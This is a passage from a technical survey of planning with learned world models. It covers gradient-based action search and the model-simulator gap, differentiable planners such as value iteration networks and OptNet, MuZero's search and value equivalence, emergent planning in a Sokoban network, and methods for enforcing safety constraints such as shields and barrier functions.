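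Distances between latent states can make this worse. In Wang and colleagues' mazes, the distance between pretrained features was often a poor measure of the number of steps between two places. After training with the penalty on bends, the distance tracked the length of the shortest path much more closely. That removes some of the traps, because a step towards the door then lowers the cost.

### The model-simulator gap

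Agrawal and colleagues compare the cost that the model predicts for a plan with the cost after executing the plan in the simulator. The difference,

Δ = C_simulator − C_model

is the model-simulator gap. On 50 unseen problems in PointMaze, where a force moves a ball through a maze, gradient descent steadily lowered C_model, but C_simulator hardly improved. For CEM, the two costs fell together and the gap stayed close to zero.

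They suggest that gradient descent can move the actions smoothly into regions that the training data don't cover, where the model is wrong. They also suggest that the cost may have many poor local minima, since training the model to predict the next state doesn't encourage well-behaved slopes with respect to the actions. CEM probably also does better because it averages over its elites, and a narrow dip in the predicted cost seldom contains enough samples to move the average. CEM is only less prone to exploiting the model's errors, though, since Tian and colleagues saw it do so on the Wall task.

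Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed the gap through a gradient search in a maze that a simulated ant has to cross. They executed plans from 720 saved states. The true distance to the current target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, then stood at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap grew from 8.6 to 16.7. With C_model = C_simulator − Δ, the direction of descent is

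−∇C_model = −∇C_simulator + ∇Δ

so every step partly improves the plan and partly increases the error in the model's favour. After about 10 steps, the second part accounted for nearly all the progress.

The same model was still useful for comparing plans that it had not helped to optimise. Liu and colleagues gave it eight candidates at a time and measured how often it picked the one that actually worked best, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. It did so 12.0% of the time when the candidates came from gradient searches, 27% when they were action sequences from the training data, and 22% when they came from a network trained to propose actions for a given goal. Picking the best of 100 such proposals, without any gradient steps, gave a true distance of 20.2, better than gradient search at any number of steps they tested. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) also replaces the gradient iterations with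 one pass through a proposal network, then chooses among the proposals.

### Fine-tuning the model for gradient planning

Agrawal and colleagues keep the gradient planner and change the model instead. They tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both starting from DINO-WM.

Online world modelling trains the model on the planner's own mistakes. The planner makes a plan by gradient descent, a simulator executes it, and the resulting states are added to the training data. The cycle repeats after the model trains on them, so the method requires a simulator during training.

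Adversarial world modelling needs only the original data. For each recorded transition from z to z′ under action a, it looks for small disturbances δ_z and δ_a that make the prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model to predict z′ all the same:

minimise over weights: average of max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Every entry of a disturbance must stay within a fixed radius. A full search for the worst disturbance would take a lot of compute, so the method takes a single gradient step that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Training then needs two backward passes per batch instead of one. The target z′ stays the same when the action is disturbed, so this training makes the model less sensitive to small changes. A large radius for the states clearly hurt planning.

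The table gives results with replanning on six simulated tasks, each with 50 problems. Rope and Granular, in which a robot arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into shape, are measured by a similarity score from 0 to 100. The other figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
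| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

With adversarial fine-tuning, gradient planning matched or beat CEM on five tasks and came within two points on the sixth, in about a tenth of the time. With 50 problems, differences of a few points mean little. Only the gradient planner used the fine-tuned model, and CEM might have gained from it too. Each plan also covers just five applications of the model, or 25 steps in most of these environments, so the product of Jacobians is still short.

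Online fine-tuning left the success rate unchanged on PushT and Wall. It also didn't shrink the gap on PointMaze, and plots of the PushT cost looked as rough as before. Agrawal and colleagues had expected data from the planner's own trajectories to correct the model where the planner goes wrong. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the gap and gave a smoother cost with a wider basin around the good plan. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the slopes matter more than coverage, and that more data and computation alone won't make gradient planning work. A new trajectory corrects the model at the points it visits, but a gradient planner also relies on how the prediction changes between those points.

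This explanation fits the evidence, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. It is also incomplete, because online fine-tuning raised success on PointMaze by 20 points but did not close the gap there.

The seventh task uses real recordings of people wearing cameras and motion sensors. The planner has to find body movements that lead to a target pose, and each action consists of 48 numbers. On the longest horizons, CEM with the original model ended further from the target pose than gradient planning did with or without fine-tuning. Random sampling covers such a high-dimensional space poorly.

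Results from Cai and colleagues support the same conclusion. They added two gradient steps for the eight best candidates to each CEM iteration, and compared this with using the same budget for extra samples. The gradient steps substantially lowered the predicted cost in ten of 52 trained models. The return rose by an average of 67.8 points in those ten (typical returns were between 500 and 950) and by 0.2 in the other 42. Nine of the ten models control a simulated humanoid or dog, with 63 or 114 numbers per plan. So gradients seem most useful where sampling leaves large search errors. But these plans were only three steps long and relied on a learned estimate for everything after that.

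### GRASP: treating the states as unknowns

Psenka and colleagues avoid the long product during most of the search. Their planner, GRASP, doesn't compute the intermediate states from the actions. It treats them as extra unknowns s[1], …, s[T−1] between the fixed start s[0] and the goal s[T], and penalises every jump that the model says the action would not produce:

minimise over states and actions: Σ ‖f(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖²

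A plan with a total of zero obeys the model at every step and ends at the goal. Until the total reaches zero, the dynamics are only a soft penalty, so the states may form an impossible path. Each term requires only one application of the model, so a GPU can evaluate all the terms at once. For linear models, the largest curvature of this total has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon. The speed of gradient descent also depends on the smallest curvature, which this bound doesn't cover.

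Two problems remain. First, the states may settle on a straight line through a wall, with one impossible jump in the middle that no small change can repair. GRASP adds random noise to the states at every iteration, which can move them off such a path. Adding noise to the states explores whole alternative routes more directly than adding it to the actions.

The second problem is that images give the model high-dimensional latent states, where a tiny change to s[t] can make it predict almost any next state, including the goal, from anywhere. The optimiser then finds these changes instead of a route. GRASP therefore treats the state that goes into the model as a constant, written s̄[t], and computes gradients only for the action and the next state.

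Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can avoid using the unreliable state gradients and still have exactly the valid plans as its minima. In a two-step plan with one free state, s[1], in the middle, the chain rule gives the loss's slope with respect to s[1] a term that multiplies the model's state gradient by the loss's sensitivity to the second prediction, f(s[1], a[1]). If the state gradient is never to matter, that sensitivity must be zero everywhere, so the loss can't depend on where the second step leads. But two models can agree on the first step and differ on the second, so that a plan reaches the goal in one and misses it in the other. The loss would have the same minima for both models, so its minima would be wrong for at least one of them.

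GRASP accepts an inexact loss. With the gradient cut, the states drift towards whatever the current actions produce, regardless of the goal, so a second term pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal g:

L = Σ ‖f(s̄[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖² + γ Σ ‖f(s̄[t], a[t]) − g‖²

where γ sets the strength of the pull. In the linear case, this loss leads only to the greedy route straight towards the goal, so GRASP depends on the noise and the curved dynamics to find detours. Every 100 iterations, it also runs some ordinary gradient descent through the complete rollout, which Psenka and colleagues call synchronisation.

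The next table shows the percentage of 500 PushT problems solved without replanning, followed by the median time in seconds for the solved ones.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 / 35 | 51.0 / 18 | 59.0 / 9 |
| 50 | 30.2 / 96 | 37.6 / 76 | 43.4 / 15 |
| 60 | 7.2 / 83 | 16.4 / 147 | 26.2 / 49 |
| 70 | 7.8 / 156 | 12.0 / 103 | 16.0 / 80 |
| 80 | 2.8 / 132 | 6.4 / 161 | 10.4 / 59 |

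GRASP was the fastest at all of these horizons and solved the most problems at horizons of 50 steps or more. At horizons of 10 to 30 steps, it had no clear advantage, and CEM solved at least as many problems on all three tasks tested.

At a horizon of 40, GRASP had a success rate of 59.0%. Letting gradients flow through the states lowered this to 46.6%. Removing the noise lowered it to 54.8%, a difference that could be chance, and removing synchronisation lowered it to 1.6%. Finishing a plan thus still requires the long product of Jacobians, even though most iterations avoid it.

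### What stays unsolved at long horizons

Even GRASP fails on nine out of ten problems at 80 steps. Psenka and colleagues count a problem as solved when the plan reaches the goal in the learned model, so a plan that exploits an error in the model counts as a success. Wang and colleagues, who executed their plans in the simulator, also tested gradient descent with DINO-WM on PushT goals 50 steps away. Without replanning, it solved 3.3%, compared with 37.6% in the table. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to read the table as a comparison of optimisers, not of working controllers. With their own trained encoders and replanning, Wang and colleagues solved between 24% and 36% of these problems.

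Replanning doesn't reliably free a stuck search. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) examined pushing tasks in 15 settings. In 12 of them, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stopped moving while the model kept predicting progress. The paper's gradient planner starts each search from the unused part of its last plan. In a typical stall, the agent moves out and back, the next image looks the same as the last one, and the planner returns almost the same plan. CEM draws new samples each time, which keeps the agent moving, but in the three settings checked, the block still stayed in place in 90–99% of CEM's failures.

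Lee and colleagues then scored 51 simple plans at each stall, both in the model and in the simulator. Where one of these plans would have solved the task, the model's predictions never gave it a lower cost than staying put. With true outcomes, the same cost function did give it a lower cost in 58% of such stalls in one setting and 77% in another, so those failures come from the model. But in 45% of the stalls in the first setting, none of the plans lowered the true cost by even 5%. Planning with a perfect model would have stalled there too, at least with those plans to choose from, because the first part of the detour did not reduce the distance to the goal.

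A better measure of distance would help with such cases. When Wang and colleagues added a second distance, computed from a coarser summary of the image, success on the 50-step PushT goals rose from 24% to 33% with one encoder and from 33% to 36% with another. But their distance is symmetric, so it can't represent a move that is easy in one direction and impossible in the other, such as pushing a block into a corner.

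## Training a network through a planner

Gradient search over actions does not change the world model's weights. In end-to-end learning, the planner is part of the network, and the loss on its plan has to correct the weights that produce its inputs. In a navigation system, for example, one network might estimate road costs from a map image and a planner would pick a route, with the cost of the actual drive as the only training signal.

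### Why a choice has no gradient

Suppose one route has a known cost of 5, and the network estimates the cost of a second route as c = 6 when it is really 4. The planner picks the first route, so the loss, which is the true cost of the chosen route, is 5. As c decreases, the loss stays at 5 until c falls below 5, then drops to 4. The slope of the loss with respect to c is therefore zero almost everywhere, as in the earlier example with travel times.

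A soft choice gives each route a share proportional to exp(−cost/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the first route gets 0.73 and the second 0.27. The loss becomes 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 4 = 4.73, with a slope of about 0.2 with respect to c, so gradient descent now lowers c, as it should. But a driver has to take one route, and an average of the two may not be drivable. If they pass a lake on opposite sides, their average runs through the water. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a real choice but moves the gradient back toward zero. At T = 0.1, the first route gets 0.99995, and the slope is 0.0005.

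Reinforcement learning often samples one option according to these probabilities and makes that option more likely if it turns out well. This doesn't require a gradient through the planner, but the gradient estimates are noisy and require many trials.

### Value iteration as repeated convolution

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planner from ordinary network layers. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of its neighbours. On a grid, every cell has its neighbours in the same relative positions, so a convolution, which applies one small table of weights at every position of an image, can update the whole map at once:

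Q[a] = convolution of R and V with the weights for action a

V ← max over a of Q[a]

R is a reward map that another part of the network computes from the input image. The convolution weights stand for discounted transition probabilities. A value iteration network (VIN) repeats the two lines K times with the same weights. Information travels one cell per repetition, so K has to grow with the size of the map.

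Taking the maximum doesn't block gradients here, because the layer passes on the value of the best action instead of the choice. If the best value rises from 7.0 to 7.1, so does the maximum. A small network turns the Q values in the agent's cell into action probabilities only at the end. This choice is also soft, but it covers a single step, and the agent can take the most likely action.

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs to imitate shortest paths and tested them on new maps with random obstacles. On 28 × 28 grids, the VIN reached the goal in 97% of cases, a standard convolutional network in 74% and a fully convolutional one in 77%. The fully convolutional network was slightly better than the VIN at predicting single steps (9% wrong against 11%), so average error again predicted success poorly. Using the same weights in every repetition also helped. When trained on a fifth of the data, the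 VIN succeeded in 98% of cases on 16 × 16 grids with shared weights, and in 92% with separate weights for each repetition.

In a second test, the input was an overhead photograph of Mars, and slopes of 10 degrees or more counted as obstacles. The VIN was trained on photographs and correct paths, without the elevation data, and succeeded in 84.8% of cases. End-to-end training therefore made obstacle labels unnecessary, although a conventional pipeline, with a classifier trained on the true obstacles and a separate planner, reached 90.3%.

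The VIN design depends on the grid. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that a convolution applies the same transition probabilities at every position. A VIN therefore can't represent a wall as a blocked move and has to give the wall a low reward instead. According to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), VINs don't learn to rule out impossible moves completely, and they often get stuck in local minima of the value map and stop moving. VINs also need a list of all the states, which camera images don't provide.

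### Differentiating the solution of an optimiser

Many control problems have continuous answers, such as a steering angle, that shift gradually when the costs change. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, made the optimiser itself a layer. The layer's output is the z that solves

minimise ½ zᵀQz + pᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

and earlier layers can supply any of the coefficients. To find the slope of the solution, the method doesn't backpropagate through the solver's iterations. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the solution. Write them as F(z, w) = 0, where w stands for the coefficients. If w changes slightly, z must change so that F stays at zero, which gives

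∂z/∂w = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w

The solver has already done most of the work for this, so the backward pass adds almost no cost.

If such a layer minimises ½(z − w)² subject to z ≤ 1, then for w = 0.6 the solution is z = 0.6, and its slope with respect to w is 1. For w = 1.4, the limit keeps z at 1 and the slope is 0, so a limit that fully determines the answer blocks the training signal. The gradient is also zero when Q is zero and all costs are linear, as in shortest-path problems, because the solution then normally sits at a corner of the permitted region and stays there until the costs change enough to make it jump to another corner.

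When actions are continuous, though, blending them can produce a good plan. *Learning to Sequence and Blend Robot Skills via Differentiable Optimization* (2022) uses an OptNet layer to learn how much weight to give each robot skill at each stage of a task.

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) applied the same idea to model predictive control. If the layer also learns the dynamics, a bad training step can make its rollouts unstable. To avoid this, *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2020) starts from a feedback rule that already stabilises the system, and optimises only corrections to that rule. Such layers can also enforce limits on actions and states.

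A successor, *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), instead fixes the controller's dynamics and limits, on the grounds that engineers often know these well enough for vehicles. The network supplies the cost terms and the targets to track, which are harder to write down. Training takes many simulated samples, and a GPU solver called WarpMPC makes this practical by solving large batches at once, although each pass still takes more computation than one through a plain network. With the limits removed, the resulting policies were as expressive as an ordinary network. Because the network doesn't learn the dynamics, the approach still needs a good model of them.

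### Calling the solver twice

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, keep the discrete solver exactly as it is and replace only its useless gradient. Let w be the vector of estimated costs and y the solver's answer, with a 1 for every part of the plan it uses and a 0 for the rest. The backward pass has three steps:

1. Compute dL/dy, the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of the answer.
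2. Run the solver again on w′ = w + λ dL/dy, which makes harmful parts of the plan look more expensive. Call the new answer y′.
3. Return (y′ − y)/λ as the gradient for w.

In the two-route example, w = (5, 6) and y = (1, 0). The true costs are 5 and 4, so dL/dy = (5, 4). With λ = 2, the solver receives costs of 15 and 14 and picks the second route, y′ = (0, 1). The gradient for c is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5, so gradient descent lowers c. With λ = 0.5, the solver receives costs of 7.5 and 8 and still picks the first route, so the gradient is zero again. So λ has to be large enough to change the plan. Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this method gives the exact gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the flat pieces of the original loss. As λ grows, the function becomes less faithful to that loss. They used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice mattered little.

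"Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers" describes a network trained to read terrain costs from maps of the computer game Warcraft II, with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as its last layer. The training data contained 10,000 maps with the correct path marked, but no terrain costs. On new 30 × 30 maps, 94% of the predicted paths had the lowest possible cost. A standard image network, ResNet18, got 96% of the training maps right but none of the new ones. Another network had to find the shortest tour through the capitals of 40 countries from pictures of their flags. It found the right tour in 97% of new cases and learned where the capitals lie in the process.

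Because the solver is unchanged, every plan is executable. However, a person must choose the solver and its graph, the total cost must be a sum over the parts of the plan, and each training step needs a second call to the solver. ResNet18 was used only to check that the tasks were hard, so the results don't show how the method compares with other planners inside networks.

### Soft logic

STRIPS preconditions are either true or false, so they also have a zero gradient. *Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025) presents Dylan, a planner that gives every statement a value between 0 and 1. A soft AND multiplies the values of an action's preconditions. If "the robot is in the kitchen" has the value 0.9 and "the bottle is in the kitchen" has 0.8, carrying the bottle gets 0.72. A soft OR combines the values from different ways of making the same statement true, and learnable weights determine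 how much each planning rule counts. After a few rounds of these steps, the goal also has a value, and its gradient reaches the rule weights.

Ye and colleagues trained these weights on two tasks, one suited to depth-first search and one to breadth-first search, and reported that the planner adapted to both. In a grid world with keys and doors, they also used Dylan to reward a reinforcement learner for completing the steps of a plan in order. On 16 × 16 grids, the standard learner PPO converged only with these rewards. This result doesn't seem to need a differentiable planner, since an ordinary one that found the same plan could provide the same rewards.

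A language model drafted the rules, and people checked them. The environment supplied the symbolic states directly, so the gradient trained the planner's own weights, not a network that extracts symbols from images.

### MuZero: learning from the search without differentiating it

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known system of this kind. MuZero avoids the problem by running an ordinary discrete search and then training a network to imitate the result.

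MuZero has three learned functions. The first encodes the observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The third outputs a policy and a value for a latent state. Monte Carlo tree search uses them to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the present state and repeatedly follows the action with the highest

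Q(s, a) + k × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average return found so far, π the network's own policy, N(s) the number of earlier visits to the state, N(s, a) the number of times the search took that action there, and k a slowly growing factor. The second term favours actions that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new state, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path.

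After 50 simulations in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, the visit counts form an improved policy. If 40 of 50 simulations began with "left", the network learns to give "left" a probability of 0.8. The loss compares predictions and targets over K = 5 steps of real play:

L = Σ over k of [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ]

The policy target comes from the search, and the value target combines observed rewards with a value from a later search. Training treats both targets as constants, so no gradient has to pass through the search's choices. Gradients still flow back through the five applications of the learned model, so the model and the encoder learn together.

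Without being given the rules, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given them, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still treats it as one of the most important ways of connecting learned models with planning, and lists several descendants, including Gumbel MuZero, which plays Go well with searches of only two or four simulations, and Stochastic MuZero, which handles environments that involve chance.

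### Value equivalence and its price

Nothing in this loss asks the latent state to resemble the real one. The aim is value equivalence: the model may be wrong about anything that makes no difference to reward. Formally, a model is value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱 if

E_model[ r + γ v(s′) ] = E_world[ r + γ v(s′) ]

from every state, for every policy in Π and every v in 𝒱. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) ties MuZero's training to a long-run version of this condition, by proving that a simplified form of the MuZero loss bounds how far a model is from meeting it.

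This saves capacity, because the model needn't predict details such as the clouds in the background of a game. But it ties the model to particular policies. Suppose pressing a button leads to a state worth 7, and the model predicts a different state that is also worth 7. The error is harmless until the agent learns to get 9 from the real state, and then the model undervalues the button. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the one with the true transition probabilities is left. A new goal can cause the same problem as a new policy, because the latent state may have dropped details that the new reward depends on.

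*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared trained MuZero models with the real environment in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the error in predicted return grew with the horizon. The error was larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also predicted the returns of the agents' later, better policies poorly, so a deeper search in those models could hardly have found those policies.

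They then let the search explore without the policy's guidance, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model to isolate the model's contribution. Planning this way failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, planning improved on the policy alone in the first two tasks but not in Breakout. Besides speeding up the search, the policy term in the search formula therefore limits model exploitation by keeping the search near actions for which the model is accurate.

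Value equivalence may not be the whole cause. A model that predicts images would also have seen little data on unlikely actions, and He and colleagues didn't test such a model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well. The model became slightly more accurate, but the contribution of planning followed the same pattern as before.

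### How much the search adds

Hamrick and colleagues switched the search on and off in different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for learning) | 46.7 |
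| To compute learning targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and to choose actions at test time | 100 |

Search helps mostly during training, by supplying better targets and better experience. By the end of training, the policy network has learned much of what the search would find, as LeCun proposed for his Mode-2 planner. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-link arm upright. Search trees two steps deep were enough to learn reasonable policies, even in Go and Sokoban.

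Searching with the real simulator instead of the learned model raised the agents' median score by only about 2 points. Breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it, did very badly even with the simulator. Because the simulator's transitions were perfect, the fault lay in the value estimates for states that the agent rarely visits.

These agents mostly faced the same task in training and testing, which favours a well-trained policy. Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt performance. With the simulator in place of the learned model, search helped more, but the score levelled off far below that of an agent trained on those mazes. A planner that learns its policy, values and model from the same experience can't rely much on any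 of them when the task differs from that experience.

### Planning inside networks that have no planner

If most of the search ends up in the weights, a network might learn to plan without a built-in search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their network, DRC, has no explicit world model and no built-in search. It is a stack of recurrent layers that each keep a grid of numbers in the shape of the board, and it runs the stack several times before each move. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

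After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels, a large ResNet 96% and a VIN 56%. The VIN was at a disadvantage because Guez and colleagues had to adapt it to a puzzle whose states don't correspond to cells of a map. In plain grid navigation, the VIN learned much faster (80% against 30% after a million steps), though DRC finished slightly ahead.

DRC also solved about 5% more of the medium levels when it had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) retrained the network and found that this effect appears within the first 70 million training steps, then keeps growing for hard levels. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest puzzles. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

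Better play after a pause doesn't prove that the network plans, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in its activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Other probes predicted where boxes would go. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time, and the network sometimes dropped an unworkable route for a longer one. It seemed to extend several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

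To test whether these routes cause the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path. They altered the network's activations to mark squares on the short path as ones the agent would never step on, and to favour the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 28% for random changes of similar size. The equivalent change for a box's route worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4% for random changes.

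This is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan from reward alone, at least in Sokoban. The architecture helped, because its layers have the shape of the board. A recurrent network of the same depth without that layout solved only 74% of Guez and colleagues' levels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in the simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

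Their experiment also shows how awkward it is to give such a network a new rule. To keep the agent off a few squares, they had to find the right directions in its activations and add them again at every step, and this didn't always work. With an explicit planner, deleting the squares from the map would have been enough.

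## Constraints that a learned planner must respect

Deleting a forbidden square from a map guarantees that no route planned on that map will cross it. A learned planner usually has no such map, so its constraints must be imposed through the training loss, the search, or a check on the finished plan. These methods differ in what they guarantee.

### Why a low average loss is not enough

Training lowers the average loss over many examples, so a rare violation barely changes it. Suppose a network follows a rule with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, it follows the rule throughout with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising this to 99% requires a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000 steps instead of 1 in 1,000. LeCun uses the same formula, (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps, to argue that language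 models can't be made reliable, but it applies equally to a learned planner that rarely breaks a rule.

In practice, violations are seldom independent. A rate of one violation per 1,000 steps could mean 100 violations in one episode and none in the next 99. A planner that exploits its model's errors can also break the rule far more often than the error on the training data suggests.

### Penalties, budgets and hard constraints

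A penalty subtracts a weight w from the reward for every step that breaks the rule. If a forbidden shortcut gains 5 points and breaks the rule once, the planner takes it whenever w is below 5. If the world model wrongly predicts only a 1% chance of the violation, that threshold rises to 500. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) notes that penalties always require choosing this weight and cannot in general guarantee zero violations.

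A constrained Markov decision process replaces the weight with a budget d:

maximise over policies: E[ Σ γ^t r[t] ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c[t] ] ≤ d

The usual method works with the Lagrangian,

E[ Σ γ^t r[t] ] − λ ( E[ Σ γ^t c[t] ] − d )

in which λ ≥ 0 acts as a penalty weight that adjusts itself. It rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used this method inside a world model and reported nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. However, the budget limits only an average. Without discounting, a policy that breaks the rule ten times in one episode out of 100 exactly meets a budget of 0.1 per episode.

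A hard constraint requires g(s[t]) ≥ 0 at every step of every possible trajectory, where g measures how far a state is from violating the constraint. When outcomes are random, there may be no completely safe action. Many methods therefore use a chance constraint, which only requires the whole trajectory to be safe with probability at least 1 − p.

A sampling planner can try to meet a hard constraint by rejecting every action sequence that violates it. Younger (2026) explains in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that no finite number of samples guarantees that any will be left. If each random action satisfies the constraint with probability 0.8, about 32 of 300 ten-step sequences survive. With 300 fifty-step sequences, the chance that any survive is 0.4%.

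### Masks and shields

The simplest way to enforce a hard constraint is an action mask, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. A chess program can mask illegal moves because the rules define them. But a mask checks only the current action, so it can permit one that makes a later crash unavoidable.

A shield looks further ahead. It needs a formal model that lists the states, the actions and their probabilities, as well as a precise definition of "unsafe". It then computes the risk of every action,

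risk(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of risk(s′, a′)

with a risk of 1 for unsafe states. This is the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state after taking action a. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates the formal model for grid worlds where an agent can slip into lava. Shielded agents had only a few violations and earned a high reward early in training. An unshielded agent that lost a point each time it slipped into the lava also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping in throughout training. So the shield didn't slow learning here, but it required the complete rules of the world.

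The guarantee holds only for the formal model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertain probabilities by letting an adversary choose the worst ones the model permits. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, so the early shields are based on little data.

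*ProSh* (2025) applies a shield to a cost budget, using a learned estimate of future costs. In deterministic environments, it bounds the total cost by γd + 2Δγ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error of that estimate. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds almost 2 to the bound.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function doesn't need a list of states. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The planner may choose only actions that satisfy

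h(s[t+1]) ≥ (1 − α) h(s[t])

with α between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there, because h(s[t]) ≥ (1 − α)^t h(s[0]). With α = 0.05 and no margin, a robot ten metres from a wall may come at most 50 centimetres closer in the next step and 47.5 in the one after.

This requires correct dynamics and, in every safe state, at least one action that satisfies the inequality. An h that depends only on distance often doesn't guarantee such an action. A fast car one metre from a wall can't stop in time, so h must also account for speed.

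Many systems use the inequality as a filter that corrects each action just before execution. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) argues that such a filter ignores the planner's long-term plan and can push the robot into short-sighted detours. Younger instead imposes the inequality at every step of a plan in the latent space of a JEPA. The planner starts from a sampled plan, replaces the model and the barrier with linear approximations around that plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats. It then reports either that the final plan satisfies the barrier in the model or that it found no such plan nearby.

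On two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, this planner had fewer violations than two sampling planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same time, though the difference could be chance. It earned significantly more reward at horizons of 20 and 30 steps. However, Younger notes that the planner enforces safety in the model and not in the environment, because both the barrier and the dynamics are learned networks. The tasks were also easier than planning from images, because every observation included the measured distance to the nearest hazard.

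### Projection and diffusion planners

A projection layer replaces a network's raw output with the nearest point of the permitted set C:

y = the point in C that minimises ‖y − y_raw‖²

The OptNet example that cut 1.4 to the limit of 1 was a projection of this kind. *Pinet* (2025) builds such a layer for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Its output lies in C for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the output, and a designer has to know C in advance. The layer can also hurt training. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that it is less clear how close such networks come to the best solution, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot.

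Whole trajectories are harder to project. The free space around an obstacle isn't convex, so moving each waypoint to the nearest free spot can make the path jump from one side to the other. *DDAT* (2025) adds that every state must be reachable from the one before, so a correction at one step affects all later ones.

These difficulties matter for diffusion planners, which generate a whole trajectory at once by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Gradient guidance adjusts each denoising step to reduce violations, which amounts to a penalty. Projected diffusion moves the noisy trajectory into the permitted set after each step. SafeDiffuser imposes a barrier inequality from one denoising step to the next, but *PC-Diffuser* points out that denoising steps are not moments in time, so the inequality doesn't control how the robot approaches an obstacle.

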